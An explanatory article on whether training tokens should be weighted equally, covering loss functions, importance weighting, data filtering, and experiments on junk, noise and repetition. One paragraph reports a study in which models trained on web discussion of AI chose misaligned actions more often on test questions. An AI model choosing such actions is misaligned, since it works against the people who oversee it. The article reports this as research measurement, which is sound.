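# Should every training token count equally when data quality differs?

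## What does it mean to weight every token equally?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Developers train one by running a very large collection of writing, the training corpus, through the network and adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until its probabilities fit that writing well. The standard method is equal weighting, which means that every piece of the corpus counts the same. A line from a physics textbook carries as much weight as a line from a diet pill advertisement or from the hundredth copy of a cookie notice.

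### Tokens and the next-token loss

A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, which has 128,256 entries for Open-1B, a small model that Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues describe in *OPEN-1B* (2026). During training, the network reads the tokens so far and assigns each token on the list a probability of coming next. An optimisation algorithm then changes the network's parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable.

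Next-token loss measures a model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025) illustrate this in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* with a phrase from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The tokenizer splits the name Melquíades into four tokens: Mel, qu, í and ades. The character has been absent from the novel for some 10,000 tokens, so the first token is hard to predict. Its loss is 3.76, a probability of about 2%. After Mel, the other three tokens are nearly certain, with losses of 0.02 or less.

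Training minimises the average of these losses. For N tokens x₁ to x_N and parameters θ, the equally weighted loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where x_{<i} stands for all the tokens before the i-th. Over its training run Open-1B's average loss on text that its developers had held back for testing fell from 6.59 to 2.58. Undoing the logarithm makes that easier to picture: at 2.58 the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens, out of more than 128,000.

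The parameters that minimize the summed loss also make the corpus as a whole most probable. This is because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, and taking the negative logarithm turns that product into the sum of the token losses. Statisticians call this way of choosing parameters maximum likelihood.

To treat tokens unequally, a developer multiplies each term by a number wᵢ, which is zero or greater:

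$$L_w(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Setting every wᵢ to 1 gives back the first formula. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the scale of the loss steady, so the developer can change the proportions among tokens without changing the size of the training steps. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (Li, Larson and Leach, 2026) gets the same effect by rescaling its weights to an average of 1. Because w times log p equals the logarithm of p to the power w, giving a token a weight of 4 has the same effect on the formula as including four copies of that token in the same context.

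Equal coefficients in the loss do not give tokens equal influence on the model, though. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 99% leaves almost nothing to correct, so it barely moves the parameters. The four pieces of "Melquíades" all have the same coefficient, but "Mel" accounts for nearly the whole correction. Influence also depends on timing. Donaghy and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which scales each update, to a tenth of its peak by the end of the run, so the same token moved the model less late in training than it would have at the peak.

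### Three places where a weight can enter

Developers can weight tokens without putting weights in the loss. When they choose which text to keep, they give each discarded document a weight of 0 and each retained one a weight of 1. They also set weights through the sampling rate, which is how often the model sees a document or source. Finally, they can multiply the loss by an explicit weight, the wᵢ in the formula. Helm and colleagues interpret a weight of 0 as ignoring a token, a weight between 0 and 1 as downsampling it, and a weight above 1 as upsampling it.

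A single number can describe both selection and sampling. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the technical report on the Soofi S model, lists the number of epochs, or complete passes, for each data source. The developers gave zero epochs to sources they considered but left out, and more than one to sources they repeated because they thought them valuable.

In a corpus of 900 tokens from a web forum and 100 from an encyclopaedia, equal weighting gives the encyclopaedia 10% of the loss terms, so the average loss is 0.9 times the forum's average plus 0.1 times the encyclopaedia's. A developer who wants the encyclopaedia to count for more could multiply its loss by 4, which raises its share of the total weight to 400 out of 1,300, or about 31%. Showing the encyclopaedia four times gives the same share, and so does removing 675 of the forum tokens, which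 leaves 100 encyclopaedia tokens out of 325.

Discarding loses text, and repeating uses extra computation on the 300 additional tokens. The multiplier avoids both problems and can also be applied to individual tokens within a document. A token with wᵢ = 0 drops out of the sum but stays in the text from which the model predicts the tokens after it.

### Equal per token is unequal per document

Under equal weighting, a document's share of the loss is proportional to its length. This matters more when lengths are uneven, and on the web they are very uneven. In *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, Foppiano (2026) examined 7.9 million PDF files from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. About 3% of the documents that contained any text held half of all the tokens. Files of three pages or fewer made up 46.2% of the collection but only 6.46% of its text. Similarly, in *RefinedGAW* (2026),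 a corpus of German academic websites, documents of at least 131,072 tokens (roughly a full-length novel) hold a quarter of all the tokens.

Averaging the loss within each document, and then across documents, makes documents count equally instead of tokens. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) compares the two methods for a text-recognition model. One group of tasks with short answers supplied 22.8% of the examples but only 5.2% of the tokens in the loss. Averaging by example gave better results on such tasks than averaging by token, and the developers eventually merged two models, one trained each way. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) allows weightings in between by giving an example with n tokens a total weight proportional to n^α. An example of 10,000 tokens counts 100 times as much as one of 100 tokens when α = 1, ten times as much when α = ½, and the same when α = 0. The team chose α = ½ for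 its longest texts.

Averaging over tokens can still weight them unequally, depending on which tokens are averaged together. Software usually averages within each batch, the group of examples used for a single update. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026) points out that a token then gets a larger coefficient when its batch contains fewer tokens. Pretraining, the long first stage on general text, largely avoids this problem because developers typically join documents end to end and slice the result into windows of fixed length, as Donaghy and colleagues did with 4,096-token windows.

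Duplicates also raise a text's weight, even if nobody intended it. In *RefinedGAW*, 32% of the texts from ordinary web pages appeared in two or more of 26 crawls. A developer who pooled the crawls without removing duplicates would weight those pages by how often the crawler found them unchanged. That frequency is often a poor guide to a text's value. *CMASS* (2026) lists the largest groups of identical documents in ClimbMix, an already filtered web corpus, and nearly all of them are failed text extractions or website boilerplate.

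*K2-V2* (2025) describes a model whose training treated the number of copies of a document as an indirect sign of its quality. A document with two to five copies got a weight of 3, and one with more than 1,000 copies got a weight of 10. The second document would count more than 1,000 times in the raw crawl, so a weight of 10 is still a large cut.

The same arithmetic applies to facts and authors. A rumour on fifty forum pages gets fifty times the weight of an equally long correction that appears once, and someone who posts every day outweighs someone who wrote one careful manual. No unit makes all of these equal at once. The token is the convention because, as Foppiano notes, it is the unit a model consumes.

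### The text that developers collect and the behaviour they want

Most large corpora consist mainly of raw web text, which people and programs published and a crawler fetched. It includes reference works and lecture notes, but also spam, pornography, menus, error messages and arguments. Trajectory corpora, which are newer, record behaviour, such as a person steering a robot arm or an AI agent repairing a program. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) represents a trajectory as a task prompt followed by alternating actions and observations. For a coding agent, the actions are its reasoning and commands, and the observations are the terminal's output.

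Like web pages, trajectories vary in quality, but automatic tests can sometimes distinguish good trajectories from bad ones. CoderForge-Preview, a public collection that *SWE-Critix* (2026) draws on, holds 258,000 attempts by a coding agent to resolve software issues. Tests passed for 155,000 of them and failed for 103,000, so treating all attempts equally would make about two in five training examples failures. Successful runs can contain mistakes too. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reports that expert demonstrations often include invalid commands or wrong arguments that the expert later notices and fixes.

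Developers want the finished model to answer factually, reason rigorously and behave safely, but neither kind of corpus is a sample of that behavior. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) note in *RHO-1* that the distribution of web data does not by itself match the ideal one for later uses. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) reports that, as a result, models trained only on next-token prediction behave erratically and make up facts, which is why companies add further stages of training.

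The text in a corpus can directly affect how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of 6.9-billion-parameter models trained with and without ordinary web discussion of AI. On one set of test questions, the model trained with this discussion chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on the filtered corpus. Maximum likelihood training fits a model to the collected text. If the developer's target is different text, a better fit to the corpus need not produce a better model. Weighting tokens is one way to move the corpus closer to the target.

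### Equally informative, or equal by default?

Disputes about equal weighting often conflate two claims. One is that all tokens are equally informative, which hardly anyone would defend. In *ESLM*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) object that the standard loss treats tokens alike although many offer little to learn from. Lin and colleagues found that 51% of the tokens in a mathematical corpus had a low loss throughout their training run.

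The other claim, which holds even though the first fails, is that equal weights are a sensible default when nobody knows which tokens matter. A developer who knows that half the tokens are useless, but cannot tell which half, gains nothing by assigning weights at random. Proposals for unequal weights also disagree on what to favour. Bal and colleagues prefer tokens with a high loss or high uncertainty, while Li and colleagues prefer words that are frequent in a passage and rare elsewhere. Helm and colleagues warn that weighting by uncertainty may favour tokens that are merely ambiguous. They also give the usual defence of the default, that equal weights lead to the true source of the text when data is unlimited, but this is a good reason to want equal weights only if the source is worth reproducing.

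In practice developers act as though they know a good deal about which text matters, at least at the level of documents. The team behind Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, began with 252.6 billion web documents, as *Olmo 3* (2025) reports. Rules against spam, foreign-language text and malformed pages left 38.8 billion, and the removal of copies left 9.7 billion. About 96% of the documents thus had a weight of zero before training started. The team then mixed the remaining web text with other sources at chosen rates. Dividing the tokens in the final mix by the tokens available gives the average weight of each source:

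| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

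A token from a mathematical web page therefore counted about eight times as much as one from the general web. Training made less than one full pass through the encyclopaedia, the favoured source in the forum example. People who train agents also weight tokens unequally within a document. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a common practice for agents that use tools, which gives a loss weight of 1 to text the agent wrote and 0 to prompts, web pages and tool results. Most of the text in such corpora comes from the environment, so most of their tokens get no weight as prediction targets.

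Open-1B is about as close to equal weighting as current models come. Its developers sampled every source at the same rate, training on 0.89 of an epoch of each without repeating any source. Yet two thirds of the mix came from a web corpus whose makers had already run it through a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents. From another source, a collection of educational web pages, Donaghy and colleagues kept only the roughly one quarter of pages that scored high enough for educational value. They did not remove the overlap between the two collections, so a page in both could still count twice.

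## When is equal weighting correct in theory?

The usual defence of equal weights is a theorem, provable in a few lines of algebra, that they lead to the true source of the text when data is unlimited. That source is whatever mixture of people and programs produced the corpus, but a model that copies the mixture can sometimes suit other uses too.

### Why training copies the corpus

Let p(x) be the probability that the process behind the corpus produces a text x, and q_θ(x) the probability that a model with parameters θ gives it. With unlimited data, the average loss settles at its expected value, which splits into two parts:

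$$-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log q_\theta(x)] = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p(x)]}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\log \frac{p(x)}{q_\theta(x)}\right]}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy is the loss that would remain for someone who knew p exactly, because text is partly unpredictable. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from predicting with q_θ instead of p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Since θ affects only the divergence, maximum likelihood amounts to finding the model with the smallest KL divergence from the data.

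Developers can measure the total loss but not the entropy of web text. They can therefore compare two models without knowing how close either is to the optimum, as Ermon and Grover point out in *Deep Generative Models Lecture 4*. For example, Open-1B's final loss of 2.58 could be mostly entropy or mostly error.

The same split works token by token. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, groups all the places in a corpus where the same context occurs. The words "She is excellent at her role as a" might precede "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". The loss is lowest when the model's probability for each continuation equals its frequency after that context. If a third of the continuations are mistakes, a model that minimizes the loss makes those mistakes a third of the time.

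Whether training recovers the true distribution p also depends on the model. Statisticians call a model well specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces p. The maximum likelihood estimate then converges to the truth as data accumulates, under mild conditions, a property called consistency. If no setting reproduces p, the model is misspecified, and Shalizi explains in a review of a monograph by the econometrician Halbert White that the estimate can at best converge to the closest approximation to the truth, measured by KL divergence. Because the divergence is an average over p, a large error on rare text adds little to it, so the best approximation for the corpus may be a poor one for a developer who cares about the rare text.

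### When only the contexts differ

Equal weighting can still be right when the corpus differs from the target distribution, provided the difference is a covariate shift. This means that inputs have different frequencies in training and in use, but the distribution of the correct output for each input stays the same. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, write the condition as p_train(x) ≠ p_target(x) with p_train(y|x) = p_target(y|x). For a language model, x is the context and y is the next token. A corpus with too little chemistry meets this condition if its few chemistry texts are as reliable as those in the target distribution.

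Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, of a Columbia University course, gives a short proof that a well-specified model needs no correction in this case. Let θ* be the parameters that reproduce the true continuations. For any other θ, the extra loss on the target is

$$R(\theta) - R(\theta^*) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{target}}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big] \ge 0$$

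Every term in this average is nonnegative and equals zero at θ*. Replacing the target's contexts with the corpus's contexts changes how much each term counts, but θ* still minimizes the average. Multiplying the terms by positive weights doesn't change this, as long as the weights depend only on the context. However, the training loss doesn't constrain the model's predictions for contexts that never occur in the corpus.

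Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that uniform weights are best when the model is correctly specified. When the model is misspecified, the best weight as the sample grows is the importance weight, p_target(x)/p_train(x). An input three times as common in the target as in the training data gets a weight of 3. This weighting makes the expected training loss equal to the expected loss on the target. At moderate sample sizes, the best weights for a misspecified model lie between uniform weights and importance weights, and Shimodaira proposed choosing them with an estimate of the expected loss.

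Fitting a straight line to the curve y = x² shows why misspecification matters. If the training points are spread evenly between 0 and 2, ordinary least squares gives a line with a slope of 2. Suppose the model will be used only on values of x between 1 and 2. The importance weights are then 2 for points in that range and 0 elsewhere, and the weighted fit has a slope of 3. At x = 2, where the true value is 4, the unweighted line predicts 3.33 and the weighted one 3.83. No straight line can match the whole curve, so the weights determine where the errors fall. A model with a squared term can match the whole curve, so it recovers y = x² with either equal or importance weights. If the data were noisy, ignoring half of the points would only make that model's estimates less precise.

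Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result to finite samples and to methods other than weighting. For large enough samples, the unweighted estimate's extra loss on the target is at most a constant times Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information (how much an observation reveals about the parameters) in the training and target distributions. They proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

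In linear regression with d input variables of variance 1 in both distributions, the trace equals d plus the squared distance between the distributions' averages. For 100 variables and averages 10 units apart, the trace rises from 100 to 200. The developer then needs about twice as much data as without the shift, however the data is weighted.

Ge and colleagues showed that when a model is misspecified, the unweighted estimate can converge to the wrong answer while the weighted one converges to the right one. But they argue that the well-specified case is increasingly relevant, because modern models are large enough to represent almost any true distribution. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) objects that misspecification also occurs in nonparametric models, whose flexibility grows with the data. Language models are flexible too, but one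 with a billion parameters cannot store every fact in a trillion tokens, so it must get some of them wrong.

The requirement that sources agree on the correct continuation of a given context is harder to meet with web data. Extra cookery pages don't change what follows "The boiling point of ethanol is" in the training data, but pages with the wrong boiling point do. When sources disagree, a more flexible model only reproduces the disagreement more exactly.

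### A worked example with two sources

Suppose that two sources complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is". Source A supplies 25% of the examples and says Canberra 96% of the time. Source B supplies the other 75%, says Canberra 40% of the time and otherwise says Sydney. If nothing in the context reveals the source, equal weighting teaches the model the overall frequency:

$$0.25 \times 0.96 + 0.75 \times 0.40 = 0.54$$

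A model that gives Canberra 54% has a loss of 0.69 on this corpus. A model that gave Canberra 96% would be more accurate about the world, but its loss would be 1.50, because it would give Sydney only 4% and the text often says Sydney. Training would push its probability for Canberra back towards 54%.

A loss weight of 9 on source A changes the frequencies that the model fits:

$$\frac{9 \times 0.25 \times 0.96 + 0.75 \times 0.40}{9 \times 0.25 + 0.75} = \frac{2.46}{3} = 0.82$$

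This is also the frequency in a corpus that is three quarters A and one quarter B. For that target, the importance weights are 0.75/0.25 = 3 for A and 0.25/0.75 = ⅓ for B, a ratio of 9 to 1. A model that isn't given the source must produce the same answer for A and B, so it is misspecified if the source is treated as part of the input. Shimodaira's result for misspecified models then applies, and training with these weights gives the best single answer for the target.

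Now suppose the context does reveal the source, perhaps because A's pages have a distinctive layout. The weighted loss is then a sum of two separate pieces, one for contexts from A and one for contexts from B. Multiplying a piece by 9 doesn't change which prediction minimizes it, so a flexible model learns 96% for A's contexts and 40% for B's with any positive weights. The model's output then depends on which source the user's prompt resembles, which is the reasoning behind tagging text.

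Real contexts usually give partial clues about which source they came from. If a phrasing is three times as common in A as in B, half of the examples with that phrasing come from A, and equal weighting teaches a probability of 68%. Giving A a weight of 9 raises this to 90%. If the phrasing is 300 times as common in A, the same weight only raises the probability from 95.4% to 95.9%. Weighting a source therefore matters most for prompts that could have come from either one.

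How the model chooses tokens also matters. If a developer makes it always choose the most likely one, it would answer Canberra every time at 54%. But if B were right only 30% of the time, the overall frequency of Canberra would be 46.5%, and the model would answer Sydney every time. Giving A modestly more weight would reverse that.

### The price in variance

Unequal weights make an estimate depend more heavily on fewer examples. If every example is equally noisy, with variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An unweighted average of n examples has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of equally weighted examples that would be just as informative, called the effective sample size:

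$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 25 examples have a weight of 9 and 75 have a weight of 1, the weights sum to 300 and their squares sum to 2,100. The effective sample size is 300²/2,100, or about 43 out of 100, and random error is about 50% larger than with equal weights. Squared weights also appear in Ge and colleagues' bound for weighted maximum likelihood. When the model is well specified, this bound is never smaller than the unweighted one.

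The example's figures for several weights show how accuracy trades against sample size when the model cannot see the source:

| Loss weight on A | Probability of Canberra | Effective sample size, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 100 |
| 3 | 68% | 75 |
| 9 | 82% | 43 |
| 27 | 90% | 31 |
| B removed | 96% | 25 |

These sample sizes assume that all examples are equally noisy, which overstates the random error from upweighting source A here. A nearly always gives the same answer, so its examples vary less than B's. With this difference included, the standard error of the estimated probability is about 3.3 percentage points with a weight of 9 and 4.4 points with equal weights. Favouring a reliable source can therefore reduce random error as well as bias. It increases random error most when the favoured examples are few and just as noisy as the rest.

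Statisticians often make importance weights less extreme to limit this drawback. Kimura and Hino describe the full weights as unbiased but numerically unstable in small samples. One remedy, which they credit to Shimodaira, raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of ½ reduces the ratio between the sources from 9 to 3, which raises the effective sample size from 43 to 75 but lowers the probability of Canberra from 82% to 68%. Another remedy caps the weights by dividing the target distribution by a mixture of the training and target distributions. With an even mixture, no weight can exceed 2, and the ratio in this example is again 3.

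A whole document's importance weight can be very large because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token of a 1,000-token document is 1% more probable under the target distribution than in the corpus, the document's weight is 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000. Developers would also have to estimate these weights, and Kimura and Hino note that the estimates become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart.

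### Why weights can fade in a neural network

All of this concerns where the loss is lowest, but in neural networks the path that training takes towards that minimum also matters. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained image classifiers to distinguish 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs, with weights between the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had largely vanished. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine runs for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the 17 votes agreed on a test image's label. For comparison, an average of 78% of single runs agreed when they had the same weighting but different random starting points.

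When data is separable, the model can classify every example correctly, so it doesn't have to misclassify dogs to get the cats right. It can then keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in every prediction. For a confident classifier, the loss on an example is roughly e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin by which the right answer leads. Giving an example a weight of 256 therefore has the same effect on its loss as reducing m by log 256, or about 5.5. That reduction matters a great deal when margins are around 3, but very little once they have grown to several hundred.

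Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear classifiers. On separable data, gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, whatever the weights. Their bound on the remaining distance after t steps has the weights in the numerator and log t in the denominator, so the weights affect the speed of convergence but not its end point. Convergence is very slow, as squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million, only halves the bound. They also found that when no line can separate the data, the weighted loss has a definite minimum on the inseparable part, and different weights lead to different solutions.

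How quickly the weights lose their influence depends on the training recipe. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to lose their influence, while developers typically fine-tuned BERT for three or four. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect because it stops the model's confidence from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not preserve the effect. Removing examples of one class changed the network's predictions even when weighting the loss did not, so the two methods are not always interchangeable.

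Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, examined the weights' effect before it fades. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 and separate common digits from rare ones by step 150, but it began to distinguish the two rare digits from each other only at about step 183. With weights inversely proportional to the digits' frequencies, it made balanced progress on all these distinctions by step 70.

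To explain this, Zhao and Thrampoulidis analysed a simplified two-layer model in which each distinction has a strength σ, determined by how many examples support it. The model learns a distinction in time proportional to 1/σ. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, σ is √R times larger for distinctions among the common classes than for those among the rare ones. With R = 10, the model learns the common distinctions about 3.2 times as fast. With weights proportional to the inverse square root of class frequency, it learns both kinds at exactly the same time, but its final state is the same with or without the weights.

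Many practical cases fall between perfectly separable data and unlimited data. In *Thumb on the Scale*, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) studied retraining a network's last layer when it has fewer parameters than there are examples. They aimed to minimise the error on whichever of two classes has the higher error. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, its textbook weight is 80/20, or 4. With one parameter for every five examples, their formula for a simple model of the data gives a weight of 7. Beyond two parameters for every five examples, no finite weight equalises the errors. Weighting also beat discarding examples from the common class in this setting, especially when data was scarce, whereas Byrd and Lipton found the reverse for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

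### What changes in pretraining

Pretraining text, unlike the images in the experiments, has no single right label for each input. For a linear model with fixed representations of contexts, Thrampoulidis showed that gradient descent matches the odds between any two tokens seen after a context to the ratio of their frequencies, provided the model is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss. Weighting the examples replaces these frequencies with weighted ones. In the capitals example, the log odds of Canberra over Sydney are 0.16 with equal weights and 1.52 with a weight of 9 on A. Both targets are finite, so longer training does not remove the difference. This matches Xu and colleagues' finding for inseparable data.

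However, unpredictable text preserves the effect of weights only as long as the model does not memorise it. In a window of 4,096 tokens, most positions have a context that appears nowhere else in the corpus, so a large enough network could memorise each continuation. The corpus would then be separable even though language is unpredictable. Byrd and Lipton tested a similar situation by giving 5% of their training images the wrong label. The weights still had little effect, since the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

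That depends largely on how often the model sees the same text. Open-1B was not trained on any text source in full even once, and its final loss was far above the zero loss of a memorised corpus. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports tests of weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training and has a similar purpose to L2 regularisation, on both next-token and diffusion models. Next-token models trained on 96 billion tokens in a single pass converged faster without weight decay. For models trained on one billion tokens repeated 96 times, removing weight decay severely worsened both the loss on new text and benchmark scores. The total number of training tokens was the same, which suggests that repetition caused the overfitting.

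Overfitting can begin after far fewer passes if the corpus is small. In experiments with 200 million tokens, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that more passes kept lowering the loss on the training text but eventually raised it on new text. Making the model larger had the same effect, even with only four passes. Four passes is not unusual for a source that developers value highly. Olmo 3's mathematical web pages had an average weight of 4.5, though that source was much larger, at 34 billion tokens. In the 200-million-token experiments, the best setting for a 300-million-parameter model used a weight decay of 1.6, compared with a default of 0.1. By analogy with Byrd and Lipton's results on L2 regularisation, such a strong penalty should also help loss weights keep some of their effect.

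Training for a single pass also favours unequal weights. The proof that a flexible model learns 96% and 40% whatever the weights applies to a model trained to convergence, and pretraining stops long before that. If Zhao and Thrampoulidis's analysis extends to text, a model learns patterns from a rare source late, and training may end before it learns them. Giving that source a higher weight would help the model learn them sooner. Their model used squared loss and a handful of classes, so experiments are needed to measure the benefit for language models.

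One experiment with importance weights in pretraining found little benefit. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) trained models on synthetic mathematical tasks, drawn from distributions in which extreme tasks were rare. The weights made the training tasks count as though they were spread evenly over their range. They improved performance slightly for one family of distributions, mainly when the test tasks were very different from typical training tasks, and had a practically negligible effect for another. In this kind of training, the model can infer the task from worked examples in the prompt, and theory predicts that weights matter least in that situation.

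## What does noisy, false or repeated text do to a model?

Theory predicts the direction of poor data's effect on a model, but not its size. To measure the size, researchers add a known amount of one defect to clean text and train otherwise identical models with and without it. The results vary widely. A corpus that is one-fifth gibberish can leave a model almost unharmed, while repeated copies of text that make up a tenth of the tokens can waste a third of the training computation.

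### Junk and the room for facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much junk text reduces the number of facts a model stores. They invented people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A program turned these facts into short English biographies, picking one of 50 sentence templates for each fact and shuffling the sentences. Since the facts were random, a model could not guess them, and the researchers knew exactly how much information there was to learn.

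They counted that information in bits. Picking one of 200 birth cities at random takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. A model that names the right city with certainty has stored all 7.6 bits, and one that gives it a probability of one half has stored 6.6. A model that considers all 200 cities equally likely has stored none. All the facts about one person come to 47.6 bits, not counting the name. For N people and a model with P parameters, the number of bits stored per parameter is

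$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left[\log_2\frac{N_0}{e^{\ell_{\text{name}}}} + \log_2\frac{S_0}{e^{\ell_{\text{facts}}}}\right]$$

where N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of facts, and the two ℓ terms are the model's average losses on a person's name and facts. Each loss is a sum over the tokens that carry the information, so filler such as "was born on" doesn't count. Perfect knowledge of a million people comes to about 55 million bits.

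Models built like GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100. The 2-bit figure held from one million to 500 million parameters, whether the networks were deep or wide. An exposure is any sentence that states the fact, in whatever words, so a single pass through a corpus can contain many.

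Allen-Zhu and Li then diluted the useful biographies until they made up only an eighth of the tokens. The other seven-eighths described 100 million other people, so many that the average one appeared less than once during training. The model still had 100 exposures to every useful fact, but it stored only a twentieth as much about the useful people. Longer training, a different kind of junk, or a tag on the useful text changed the result:

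| Junk (7/8 of tokens) | Tag on useful text | Exposures per useful fact | Useful knowledge stored, relative to no junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million people | No | 100 | 1/20 |
| 100 million people | No | 300 | 1/3 |
| 100 million people | No | 600 | 2/3 |
| 100 million people | No | 1,000 | About 3/4 |
| 1,000 people | No | 100 | 1 |
| 100 million people | Yes | 100 | 1/2 |
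| 100 million people | Yes | 300 | 1 |

The run with 1,000 exposures took 80 times as much training as the clean run with 100, yet the model still stored less knowledge. By contrast, junk about only 1,000 people did no harm, even though it filled just as much of the corpus. This is probably because a model soon learns a thousand biographies, after which their loss is close to zero and they hardly change the parameters. Biographies of people who appear only once stay unpredictable, so their loss stays high and they keep changing the parameters to fit facts that will not come up again.

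The tag was a special token at the start of every useful biography. It reduced the damage from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, without any explanation of what it meant. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every paragraph from Wikipedia, and conclude that models can learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge. This fits the two-source example, in which a model that can recognise the source learns separate predictions for each source.

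The junk in this experiment was grammatical and had the same format as the useful text, but its facts were rare. Spam usually differs from an encyclopaedia in style and layout, which acts as a weak tag for the model, so a twentyfold loss is probably close to the worst case. The definition also awkwardly counts an accurate birth date as junk if it appears on only one web page, because that is too rare for the model to retain it.

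### Why some random noise is nearly harmless

Broken text encodings and abandoned websites leave gibberish in web corpora. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) imitated this gibberish by adding sequences of random tokens to OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 billion tokens. They then trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on the mixtures. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when 5% of the data was noise, and by about 1% when 20% was noise. The gap shrank when they compared models that had seen the same amount of clean data, so part of this small increase came from noise taking the place of clean text.

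Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, used the same corpus and model size but corrupted the data differently, by replacing the tokens to be predicted with random ones. They kept the amount of correct data constant and added corrupted data until half of the targets were wrong. The loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59, which they call a modest increase. Undoing the logarithm makes the increase look larger, because the model's uncertainty went from that of a choice among 18 equally likely tokens to that of a choice among 36.

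Maximum likelihood predicts almost exactly that doubling. If nothing in the context shows which targets are random, the best model gives half of its probability to noise, spread thinly over some 50,000 tokens. This halves the right token's probability and adds log 2, or 0.69, to the loss, close to the measured increase of 0.72. By the same arithmetic, 20% noise that the context didn't reveal would add 0.22, or about 8% of a loss of 2.87, whereas Ru and colleagues measured about 1%. Their gibberish came in whole sequences, so a few tokens were enough to reveal it, and the model could predict noise after noise and ordinary text after ordinary text. In their theoretical explanation, they also assume that the contexts found in gibberish never occur in clean text.

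Noise can also stop training from working. Peng and Jin found that with their usual settings, training failed to converge once there was one corrupted token for every two correct ones. To average out the random errors within each update, they had to double the batch size at that noise level and multiply it by twelve when half of the targets were wrong.

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, looked for this kind of failure in models of up to 5.2 billion parameters. They repeated each setting with 20 random seeds and counted the runs in which the loss climbed by more than 0.5 and stayed there for at least 600 steps. No run on clean data failed. With noise, the failure rate depended on several choices:

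- Noise drawn from five tokens caused more failures than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary of 200,000. How common those five tokens were in ordinary text made almost no difference.
- Inserting noise between the real tokens was worse than overwriting them.
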